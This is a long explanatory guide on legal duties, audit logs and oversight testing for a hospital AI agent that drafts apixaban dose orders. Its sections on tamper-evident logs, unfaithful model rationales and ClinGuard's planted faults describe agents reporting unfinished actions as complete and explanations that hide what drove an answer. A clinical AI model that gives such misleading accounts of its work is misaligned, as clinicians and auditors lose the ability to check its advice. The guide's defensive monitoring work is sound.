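Vendors sometimes advertise audit trails as "Part 11 compliant", referring to the FDA regulation on electronic records and signatures. Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, as well as those submitted to the agency. A company that runs a clinical trial of an agent to support a device application must follow it for the trial records, and a device manufacturer must follow it for any required quality records it keeps electronically.

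Part 11 does not apply to an ordinary anticoagulant order just because the order is electronic or an agent drafted it. If the patient is in a drug trial, the order may become trial data. Even then, the FDA has said in guidance that it does not intend to assess hospitals' EHR systems against Part 11. The regulation does apply to the data once they enter the trial sponsor's electronic system.

Part 11 requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail of each entry, change and deletion in the records it covers. The earlier value must stay visible after a change, and the trail must be kept at least as long as the record. A hospital could sensibly copy these features for its agent's drafts, but a vendor's claim to provide them doesn't show that the hospital has met any of its own duties.

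If the agent is a medical device, FDA rules also require the hospital to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and to keep its file on each event for two years. The FDA's criteria for independent review help determine whether the agent is a device.

### State laws on clinical care

Some states regulate clinicians' use of AI directly. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations, provided they review the records it creates in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use AI. Illinois has required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated treatment plans in psychotherapy since August 2025.

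California's Assembly Bill 3030 took effect in January 2025 and covers messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't specify how to prove that review. A clinic that omits the disclaimer would be wise to record who read each message, because the omission is lawful only if the review took place.

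Laws on insurers' coverage decisions are separate from rules on clinical care, even when news reports discuss the two together. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes Texas Senate Bill 815, which bars health plans from using AI to make an adverse determination, such as a finding that treatment isn't medically necessary, and lets the state's insurance department audit the plans' systems. The bill doesn't specify how a hospital should review an anticoagulant order or what records it should keep afterwards.

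### The EU AI Act's log requirements

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the log that the bleeding patient's family would need. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions, so an agent that drafts drug orders would almost certainly be high-risk.

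The Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which would be the hospital. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, sets out the provider's part:

1. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after launch and check how it operates in use.
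2. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.
3. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
4. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This describes the design and testing, and wouldn't reveal which kidney result the agent used for one patient.

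Article 26 gives the hospital a matching duty to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the vendor may hold all the useful logs, so the hospital could comply with Article 26 while keeping almost nothing. The contract should state which logs each party holds and how quickly the hospital can get the vendor's.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for clinical care. If a German doctor signed an order on 1 March 2029, for example, the minimum would expire that September. German law would require the practice to keep the treatment record for ten years after treatment ended, so the practice could still have the order nearly a decade after deleting the logs that showed how the agent produced it.

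### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what meaningful review needs, but the article doesn't mention time. A doctor with 45 seconds per recommendation arguably lacks the necessary support, but a hospital that wants to be sure its doctors have enough time will have to set its own standard.

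The Act requires proof of individual review in one area outside medicine. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone's face to a database, at least two competent people generally have to verify the match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. The Act has no such rule for drug doses, so a log that recorded all of the agent's actions but none of the doctor's could still satisfy Article 12.

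### Postponed dates and medical devices

None of these duties applies to a medical-device agent yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), amended the AI Act and moved its high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026.

The deadline for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, is now 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act is 2 December 2027. These uses include emergency patient triage, so a hospital with a triage agent should plan for the earlier date unless its lawyers conclude otherwise.

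The amendments gave medical devices a limited arrangement to reduce overlap between the AI Act and device law, rather than the full exemption from the Act's direct application that machinery received. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit for which products. It can limit a requirement only where the product legislation gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

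The Commission has the power to limit Articles 12, 14, 18 and 19, so the manufacturer's logging and oversight duties could still shrink. That power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital can expect its own duties to remain whatever the Commission decides. It would therefore be risky for a hospital to wait for that decision before negotiating over logs.

### EU device and data-protection law

The EU Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after the last device of that type goes on the market, or 15 years for implants. Manufacturers must also monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. The regulation sets no retention period for logs of individual recommendations.

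The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a hospital to be able to show that it handles patient data lawfully, which is a reason to keep records, but it also forbids keeping personal data for longer than the hospital needs them. Possible future use is a poor justification for storing every intermediate step an agent takes in a patient's file. A better policy would keep what is necessary to explain a treatment decision for as long as the medical record is kept, and delete the engineers' detailed fault logs after some months.

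Most rules on access logs are still national. The European Health Data Space Regulation will let patients see who has opened their electronic health data, and this information must stay available for at least three years after each access. These requirements begin in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in 2031 for test results, images and discharge reports.

GDPR's Article 22 gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that the article does not cover most clinical AI because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight can therefore weaken a patient's legal claim to an explanation of the agent's advice.

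A clinician's signature may not always be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The case was not about healthcare, but a court might take a similar view of an agent whose drafts doctors approve unread. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not clearly extend to an agent that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

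### England's clinical safety standards

The AI Act doesn't normally bind a hospital in England that uses an agent for its own patients. UK data-protection law still applies, with much the same limits on storage as the GDPR. The National Health Service (NHS) also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy and use it. NHS England treats both as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and contracts often require vendors to show that they comply.

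Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a suitably qualified clinician as clinical safety officer. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists how the software could harm patients and what controls reduce the risk. It also writes a safety case, which gives the argument and evidence that the software is safe enough for its intended use. Both documents go into a clinical risk management file that the organisation must maintain for the life of the system.

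For the anticoagulant agent, the hazard log might include "agent calculates dose from an outdated kidney result", with the doctor's review as one control. The hospital would then need evidence that doctors catch this error. The standards are useful because they make someone write down that the system's safety depends on review, but they don't require a log of each recommendation or sign-off.

The patient's own record is covered by the NHS Records Management Code, under which adult hospital records are usually kept for at least eight years after discharge. The current safety standards date from 2018, before agents of this kind existed, so a hospital should check whether they have been replaced before it starts a safety case.

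### Duties and retention periods

| Duty | Responsible party | Retention period | Date in force | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: patient's medical record | Hospital | At least 5 years under Medicare, often longer under state law | Now | Binding on Medicare hospitals |
| US: HIPAA audit controls for access logs | Healthcare provider, and vendors that handle its patient data | None stated for raw logs | Now | Binding |
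| US: HIPAA security policies and required documentation | The same organisations | 6 years from creation or from when last in effect, whichever is later | Now | Binding |
| US: decision-support disclosures under HTI-1 | Developer of certified software | None for individual recommendations | Ends 28 December 2026 | Condition of a voluntary certification |
| US: Part 11 audit trail | Trial sponsors, device makers and others with FDA-required electronic records | At least as long as the underlying record | Now | Binding for those records only |
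| US: file on a harmful device event | Hospital | 2 years from the event | Now | Binding if the agent is a device |
| EU: AI system's logs, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider | At least 6 months | 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Binding, but the Commission may limit it |
| EU: AI system's logs, Article 26 | Hospital, as deployer | At least 6 months | 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Binding |
| EU: AI technical documentation, Article 18 | Provider | 10 years | 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Binding, but the Commission may limit it |
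| EU: device technical documentation | Manufacturer | At least 10 years after the last device goes on the market, 15 for implants | Now | Binding |
| EU: limit on storing personal data under GDPR | Hospital, and the vendor for data it controls | No longer than necessary | Now | Binding |
| England: risk management file under DCB0129 | Manufacturer | Life of the system | Now | Mandatory NHS standard, often also a contract term |
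| England: risk management file under DCB0160 | Deploying organisation | Life of the system | Now | Mandatory NHS standard |
| England: adult hospital record | Hospital | Usually at least 8 years after discharge | Now | NHS code of practice |

### No rule requires the clinician's reasoning

None of the federal, EU or English rules above requires a doctor to record why they accepted or rejected an agent's recommendation. The Texas, California and Illinois laws require review in some situations, but they don't require reviewers to record their reasons either.

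Some rules come fairly close to requiring doctors to record why they accepted an agent's advice. Medicare requires a hospital record to contain information that supports the diagnosis, and a note such as "atrial fibrillation on ECG" would do that without explaining why the doctor trusted the agent's dose. Part 11 requires a signature to show its meaning, such as "review" or "approval", but not why the person signed. In the UK, the General Medical Council's professional standards tell doctors to record their decisions, including decisions to take no action. That would cover a doctor who agrees with an agent that a patient needs no anticoagulant, though the doctor could comply without mentioning the agent.

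A general rule requiring written reasons might not help much, because staff can come to treat them as automatically as any other mandatory step. If a hospital asks for a short reason in full reviews, its policy should describe the requirement as the hospital's own safety measure, so that staff don't mistake a missing reason for a breach of the law or a completed form for legal proof of careful review.

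## Making a record from which one decision can be reconstructed

A hospital needs an audit record to explain one decision two years later, because the records the law requires may not be enough. An audit record is the linked evidence from which someone can reconstruct a recommendation, its review and its result.

### A rejected dose change

In this invented case, an 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation takes 5 mg of apixaban, an anticoagulant, twice a day. At a clinic visit, an agent recommends reducing the dose to 2.5 mg, and the physician rejects the change.

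The US label for apixaban recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of these criteria:

- age 80 or over
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, of 1.5 mg/dL or more

The agent found a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and a weight of 58 kg, so it counted two criteria for a lower dose, age and weight. But the weight was two years old. The patient now weighs 71 kg and meets only the age criterion, so the label's dose is still 5 mg. The label also lowers the dose for people on certain interacting drugs, which this patient doesn't take. The European label also lowers it for a creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min, but this patient's is at least 40 by the usual formula.

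The EHR might record all this as "Apixaban 2.5 mg: rejected", with the physician's name and the time. A full record would have about twelve fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and encounter | Whose care was this, and at which visit? | Patient number, clinic visit of 3 March 2026 |
| Agent and model version | Which software produced the advice? | Agent release 4.2 and the exact version of its language model |
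| Instructions and guideline version | What rules did the agent have? | Dosing instructions, version 12, and the edition of the drug label |
| Input values with dates | What data did the agent use, and how old were they? | Age 82; weight 58 kg, 20 February 2024; creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, 26 February 2026 |
| Retrieved sources | What did the agent read or fail to open? | Dosing section of the label, medication list; one scanned letter not read |
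| Tool calls | What did the agent do, and did each step work? | Weight search returned one result; draft order saved |
| Recommendation and stated uncertainty | What did the agent advise, and how confident was the wording? | 2.5 mg twice a day, "high confidence" |
| What the screen displayed | What could the physician see before deciding? | The dose, a short rationale, and "weight 58 kg" with no date |
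| Response and reason | What did the physician decide, and why? | Rejected: "Weight today 71 kg. Only age criterion met." |
| Times | In what order did things happen? | Agent read the chart 09:12; draft appeared 09:13; nurse entered new weight 09:16; physician rejected draft 09:19 |
| Order carried out | What did the patient receive? | 5 mg order still active; pharmacy dispensed it at 10:40 |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards? | No bleed or stroke by the six-month check |

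An investigator could learn far more from this than from the bare entry.

| Investigator's question | Bare "rejected" entry | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who rejected the change, and when? | Known | Known |
| Did the recommendation fit the label? | Unknown | No, because the weight was out of date. |
| Could the agent have found today's weight? | Unknown | No. The nurse entered it four minutes after the agent read the chart. |
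| Did the physician have a sound reason? | Unknown | Yes, and it matches the weight in the chart. |
| Did the screen make the error easy to miss? | Unknown | Yes. It left out the date of the weight. |
| Did the patient get the right dose? | Unknown | The pharmacy dispensed 5 mg. |
| Could other patients be affected? | No way to search | The hospital can search for other doses based on old weights. |

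If this patient has a serious bleed a year later, the bare entry will reflect badly on the physician, who apparently overruled advice to give less of a drug that causes bleeding. Even the full record can't show how carefully the physician thought about the case or whether the scales were accurate.

The record may need to give three times for a single input: when staff measured it, when they entered it, and when the agent read it. Here, the nurse weighed the patient at 09:05 but didn't enter the result until 09:16. The agent's search worked, so the better remedy is a rule that stops the agent from calculating a dose from a two-year-old weight. If the nurse had entered the new weight straight away, the search would have been at fault and an engineer would need to fix it.

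The display is probably the hardest field to capture. The hospital can save an image of the screen, or the exact text and the layout version. It should also note which facts were visible only after a click.

### What the existing standards cover

Hospitals can base part of this record on ISO 27789, the international standard on audit trails for electronic health records. It calls for an entry whenever a user reads, creates, updates or archives a patient's information. Each entry identifies at least the user, the patient, the action and the time, and links to the clinical data but doesn't include them. In the apixaban case, an entry could show that the agent's account opened a weight, but an investigator would have to follow the link to find the 58 kg.

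ASTM E2147, a US specification, asks for similar details in access logs and also covers logs of disclosures to outside parties.

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes profiles that explain how to combine existing standards. Under its Audit Trail and Node Authentication profile, systems prove their identity to one another and send audit messages to a central repository. This helps when the agent, the EHR and the pharmacy system come from different vendors.

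HL7 FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data, has two relevant types of record. An AuditEvent describes an action, such as a user opening a laboratory result, and is used mainly for security. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, so it could link the draft apixaban order to the agent, the 58 kg weight and the physician who reviewed the draft.

A Provenance record has to refer to another saved record. If the EHR discards rejected drafts, a Provenance record of the rejection may have nothing to refer to. The hospital should therefore keep each rejected draft as a cancelled proposal.

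HL7's CDS Hooks standard, which connects decision-support software to an EHR, lets the EHR report whether a clinician accepted or overrode advice, when, and why, but doesn't require this reporting.

Together, these standards handle identities, actions and times well, and they can link inputs to orders. They leave several other matters to the hospital and vendor:

- which instructions and guideline editions to save, and for how long
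- how to capture what was on the screen
- what the agent's "high confidence" means, since there is no common scale
- when the physician must give a reason, and which reasons to offer as choices
- which outcomes to look for, how long to wait, and who adds them
- how to give each recommendation one identifier that follows it through every log

Without the identifier, an investigator has to match entries by patient and time, which gets difficult when an agent revises the same draft three times in a morning.

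### Newer standards for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems of any kind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on until February 2026, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including users' requests and the results, inputs outside the system's normal range, and human oversight. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

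The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is also preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act. An earlier plan covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. Logging and oversight now have separate drafts. CEN's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published in May 2027.

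The oversight draft followed in August. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes overload, tests for automation bias, and functions that let people disregard, override or reverse an output. According to DIN, the German consultation ran until 7 October 2026. Both drafts could still change, so a vendor can't yet claim to meet a finished European standard.

The logging draft usefully defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't occur. A log could therefore show that an agent didn't draft an anticoagulant order when it should have. Where harm would be irreversible, the draft would also extend log retention until people can identify the harm and trace its cause.

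However, the draft has a narrower aim than reconstructing a clinical decision. It defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" to check that the system matched the marketed version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could probably meet that definition without recording the physician's reason for rejecting the apixaban change. The draft's contents list mentions the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification.

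### Clocks, access and corrections

Small clock errors can change the conclusion of an investigation. Suppose the agent's server runs five minutes fast. The agent reads the chart at 09:12 but logs the reading as 09:17. If a nurse enters a new weight at 09:16, the agent appears to have missed a weight that was already in the chart. IHE's Consistent Time profile has systems set their clocks from a shared source, with a median error of less than one second. The hospital should also record the time zone, especially if the vendor's servers are in another country.

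An audit record contains sensitive information about patients and staff, and few people need to see all of it. The treating team needs the recommendation and the physician's reason, while engineers can often work without the patient's identity. Nobody who runs the agent should be able to edit or delete entries. The system should also log each time someone opens a record.

Staff will sometimes need to correct an entry. Suppose the nurse discovers a day later that the 71 kg belonged to the next patient and that this patient weighs 59 kg. The patient then meets two of the label's criteria, and the agent's recommendation was right by luck. If the correction overwrites the 71 kg, the physician will appear to have rejected good advice for a reason the chart contradicts. The system should instead keep the old value visible and add the new weight, with who corrected it, when and why. FHIR allows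 numbered versions of a record but doesn't require a server to keep the old ones, so the hospital needs to check that its server does.

### Making tampering visible

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single digit gives a completely different one. In a chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

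H₂ = hash(entry 2 + H₁)

H₃ = hash(entry 3 + H₂)

If someone changes the 58 kg weight in entry 2 to 71 kg to hide the agent's mistake, the entry no longer matches H₂. If that person also replaces H₂, H₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later code, or cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks sound. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) therefore says the hospital should also regularly send the latest code to an outside witness, store the log on media that can't be overwritten, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. If the hospital sends the code only once a day, someone could still rewrite the entries made since the last code was sent.

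A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the agent logs the wrong weight to begin with, every code will still match.

The hospital also needs to plan for deletion, because removing a patient's data from the middle of a chain would look like tampering. It can store the clinical data separately, so that the chain holds only codes calculated from that data. It should add a random value to the data before calculating each code. Otherwise, someone could work out a patient's weight by trying every plausible number until the code matched.

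### ClinGuard

ClinGuard is a proposed layer of software between an agent and a hospital's systems. The agent can only propose actions. A separate component checks each proposal against fixed rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

Each proposal gets a decision record that includes the data the system received, the sources, the rules and their versions, the rejected alternatives, the people responsible for sign-off, and the result of the action. These sections cover most of the fields in the apixaban record, but none of those listed is specifically for what the clinician saw.

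The researchers tested ClinGuard's checks by planting five kinds of fault in an agent's proposals, such as an invented policy number or a half-finished action reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on records of past patients. For the synthetic patients, it caught at least 99% of each of the other four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites. The unaltered proposals for these patients already lacked the required document, so the check often couldn't distinguish them from the altered ones.

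The checks and record-keeping took less than 1% of the processing time, and verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second. On these figures, computing time is not a good reason to leave out tamper evidence.

The tests show that the checks work as designed, but they provide little evidence about errors an agent makes on its own, because the researchers derived the faults from the checks. None of the proposals reached approval, so the tests never followed an approved action to its end. The connection that would write to a commercial EHR doesn't exist yet, and the worked example concerned finding places in skilled nursing facilities, not prescribing. Wu and colleagues don't claim clinical benefit and propose a trial at Duke to test for it. Three of them are inventors on a pending patent application for the methods.

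One planted fault was an outdated copy of the patient's data. A check for this might flag that the nurse had entered a new weight after the agent read the chart. But if nobody had weighed the patient that day, the 58 kg would have been the latest weight on file and could have passed the check, unless the hospital had a rule limiting how old a weight may be.

ClinGuard also does not authorise any action it can't record. A logging fault could therefore delay a drug, so clinicians would need a way to order it without the agent.

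### Why a written rationale isn't proof

The agent in the apixaban case might explain its advice by writing, "The patient is over 80 and weighs less than 60 kg." This may not be how it chose the dose, because a language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next, and doesn't use a log of its own calculations. The explanation could be accurate, or it could be a plausible reason for a dose that the model took from an old discharge letter.

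*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment showing that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models may explain their answers better, but a hospital can't assume that its agent does.

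The tool log is stronger evidence than the agent's rationale because software other than the agent can record which weight the agent retrieved. But the log shows only that the agent had the 58 kg weight, not that the weight determined the dose. The hospital should still save the rationale, since the physician may have relied on it, but should store it with the record of what the screen displayed.

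### Decision2Care

Bao and colleagues' system, Decision2Care, gives a model a series of multiple-choice questions instead of using written rationales. The model returns a probability for each option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the system orders a test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 50%. It logs every question, the patient data at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

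A reviewer can therefore rerun the decision with one fact changed. If a system of this kind had recommended the lower apixaban dose, the reviewer could replace the old weight of 58 kg with 71 kg. A switch to 5 mg would be good evidence that the old weight had caused the error. Rerunning the decision without the discharge letter would test the other explanation.

Bao and colleagues studied a diagnostic system using the records of 546 past emergency admissions. The system made four wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and they traced each one to a single imaging report. When they removed that report, the system got three of the four right. Among patients with pancreatitis whose records included lipase or amylase results, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points.

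This approach may be somewhat less accurate. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of the admissions correctly, while a language-model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7% depending on the model it used. The system also considers only the options on its list, so if the right dose is missing, the log can look complete without showing what went wrong. The probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each option, but finding out why requires a rerun.

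The study used only past records. Three intensive care clinicians reviewed the system's predictions of death in 72 cases, taking a median of 1.2 minutes per review. The study didn't test whether clinicians would read the log in everyday work or make better decisions with it. It also didn't establish whether the stated probabilities match how often the system is right.

A rerun is possible only while the hospital can still use the same model. If the vendor retires the model after a year, a version number in the record will identify it, but the hospital won't be able to run it. The contract should specify how long old model versions will remain available. Because the model's answers can vary between runs, the reviewer should also run each version of the question several times.

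### How much to record

Storing text is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 0.2 MB per record, the invented service with 480 recommendations a day would produce about 35 GB a year. If each record also included a screen image and took 1 MB, the total would be about 175 GB. Copies of scans would take far more space, so it is better to link to the originals, as long as the EHR keeps the exact version the agent used.

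Privacy is a stronger reason to record less. If the agent reads a patient's whole chart to check one apixaban dose, a complete copy of its inputs would duplicate unrelated psychiatric notes and family history. The record could instead hold the values used for the dose and a list of links to the other documents the agent opened. This would make an unexpected influence, such as the discharge letter, harder to investigate, but an investigator could still find it through the links.

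Detailed logs also let managers monitor staff, including how many seconds a doctor spent on each draft. Doctors who know this may leave screens open or write reasons to protect themselves. Before launch, the hospital should decide who may use the logs to judge individual doctors, and tell the staff.

Software can fill in most of the fields, so the physician's reason is the main addition to the workload. In the invented service, each physician reviews 24 recommendations a day before they take effect. If typing a reason takes 15 seconds, doing so for every recommendation would take 6 minutes, and the time budget has only 3 minutes left. Typing reasons only for the six full reviews would take 90 seconds. For brief reviews, the screen could offer one-click reasons for a rejection, such as "data out of date", with space for a comment.

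The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down, and that developers can't fully know what to log until the system is running. The first list of fields is therefore likely to be wrong in places. Before launch, the hospital can ask someone who wasn't involved in several test cases to work out what happened from the records. If that person has to phone the physician to find out which weight was on the screen, the record needs another field.

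## Using the records to test whether oversight works

A good audit record can show why one physician kept a patient on 5 mg of apixaban, but the hospital has to examine many records together to find out whether the other physicians catch most of the agent's errors. The easiest figures to collect are poor evidence of whether reviewers made the right decisions.

### What the usual measures can show

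The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians approve unchanged, can't distinguish clinicians who catch an agent's errors from those who approve its drafts unread. Suppose two clinics each accept 95% of an agent's drafts. At one, 95% of the drafts are right and the physicians reject the rest. At the other, 10% of the drafts are wrong and the physicians approve most of those without reading them.

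The override rate has the same weakness. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician chose doses for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing invented AI advice. For two of the six, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones.

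The override rate depends on three things:

override rate = e × k + (1 − e) × f

where e is the agent's error rate, k is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that clinicians wrongly reject. If physicians behaved as they did in the simulation and 3% of recommendations were wrong, they would override 30.6% of them. If the catch rate then fell from 83% to 40%, the override rate would slip only to 29.3%. A manager who watched that figure would hardly notice that reviewers had begun to miss most errors.

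Review time is more informative when it is very short. Nobody can check a kidney result in three seconds, but a three-minute review may include a phone call. Even attentive reviewers may not check the right things. In the simulation, eye-tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they made 37% more fixations on unsafe advice than on safe advice, but didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often when the advice was unsafe.

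Time to escalation is measured from the trigger to a response by someone who can act. It can reveal poor night cover, but it leaves out every case that nobody escalated. An average of answered cases also omits the worst delays, so the hospital should count unanswered cases as late.

| Measure | A reassuring figure could also mean | Blinded reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| High acceptance rate | Clinicians approve drafts unread. | Whether the approved orders were right |
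| Steady override rate | Clinicians reject good advice and miss bad advice. | Whether each override improved the order |
| Long review time | The screen was open while the doctor did something else. | Whether longer reviews led to better decisions |
| Short time to escalation | Someone acknowledged the case but did nothing, or staff never escalated the hard cases. | Whether the patient got the right response, including patients with no escalation |

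In a blinded review, a clinician who was not involved in the case sees the chart as it stood when the recommendation appeared and writes down what should have happened. The reviewer then rates the agent's draft and the final order without knowing which is which. The reviewer doesn't learn the outcome until the end, because someone who knows that the patient bled will judge the dose more harshly.

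The reviewer should judge the clinician's final order rather than what the clinician clicked in response to the alert. When experts reviewed responses to red alerts at Penda, most of the responses they judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice.

### A monthly procedure

The figures below are illustrative and assume that the invented service works 20 days a month.

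1. Sample by risk. In a month, physicians give 960 recommendations a full review and 2,880 a brief one, and another 5,760 go ahead without prior review. The hospital could draw 96, 144 and 300 of these at random, including cases in which the agent recommended nothing. It should also examine every complaint and known harm, but keep these out of the error rates.
2. Re-review the cases blind. Two reviewers rate each of the 240 cases from the upper tiers, and a senior clinician settles serious disagreements. One reviewer is enough for the rest.
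3. Run seeded errors in simulation. The hospital places known wrong recommendations among correct ones in a copy of the EHR with invented patients, so no wrong order can reach a pharmacy. Some should be subtle, such as a dose based on an old weight, because extreme doses like those in the intensive care simulation are easier to spot.
4. Compare shifts and patient groups. Nights, weekends and the busiest hours deserve separate figures, as do patients with kidney disease, older patients and those who need an interpreter.
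5. Investigate. Staff use the audit records to find out what the agent retrieved, what was on the screen and how long the queue was.
6. Change the agent, the staffing or the review tier, and check the result the following month.

Because the hospital samples some tiers more heavily than others, it has to weight each error by the number of cases that the sampled case represents. Suppose reviewers find 6 wrong final orders among the 96 full reviews and 3 among the 144 brief ones. The unweighted share is 9 of 240, or 3.8%. But each full-review case represents 10 cases and each brief one represents 20, so the best estimate is 120 wrong orders among 3,840, or 3.1%.

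The blinded review takes 50 hours a month, at 5 minutes per case for each reviewer in the upper tiers and 2 minutes for the low-risk cases. That is a lot compared with the 112 hours the physicians spend on the original reviews, so the hospital may want to draw smaller samples once the first few months have gone well.

### No errors in 300 low-risk cases

Suppose reviewers examine the 300 low-risk cases and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, the hospital can solve

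(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

An error rate of up to 1% would mean up to 58 errors a month among the 5,760 recommendations. This upper bound also assumes that the auditors spot every error. If they spot only 60%, it rises to about 1.7%.

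The result is even less informative about small groups. If 15 of the 300 patients have severe kidney disease and the review finds no errors among them, the upper bound on that group's error rate is still 18%. For a more precise estimate, the hospital would have to sample such patients more heavily or combine several months of records.

### Catching 60 of 100 seeded errors

If physicians catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the simplest 95% interval for the catch rate is

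0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

The Wilson method, which is more accurate for proportions, gives an interval of about 50% to 69% for the share of errors caught. If physicians reviewed all 480 daily recommendations and 3% were wrong, they would miss between 4.5 and 7.2 errors a day.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 100 answers come from only eight physicians. One careless reviewer could account for a dozen of the misses. Physicians may also perform better in a test than in routine work.

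Comparing groups requires far more data. If the day shift catches 33 of 50 errors and the night shift 27 of 50, the gap is 12 points, but the 95% interval runs from 7 points in favour of the night shift to 31 in favour of the day shift. The hospital would need nearly 400 seeded errors per shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 60% and 50%. A hospital that compares 20 groups every month should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so it should repeat the test after a surprising result before acting on it, unless waiting could seriously harm patients.

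If one test case in five contains an error, 100 seeded errors require 500 cases. At 4 minutes each, that is about 4 hours per physician. Running a third of the test each month and combining the results every quarter would be more realistic.

The pattern of errors can suggest what to change:

| What the audit finds | Likely problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals are common when the queue is long. | Reviewers lack time. | Add reviewers at those hours, or switch off the agent's least useful recommendations. |
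| Wrong approvals involve old data at all hours. | The screen hides the dates, or the agent accepts stale values. | Show the dates and block drafts that rely on old results. |
| Clinician and agent make the same mistake. | Their errors overlap. | Add a new source of information, such as a repeat test. |
| A serious error appears among recommendations that nobody reviewed first. | The tier is too low. | Return that type to review before action. |
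| Clinicians reject many correct drafts. | They distrust the agent or can't check its advice quickly. | Show the source data beside the draft and remove repeats. |

### Auditing every decision along the way

An audit that checks only the final diagnosis or order can miss dangerous errors earlier in a patient's stay. An agent might diagnose a heart attack correctly by discharge but fail to recommend an essential drug on the first day.

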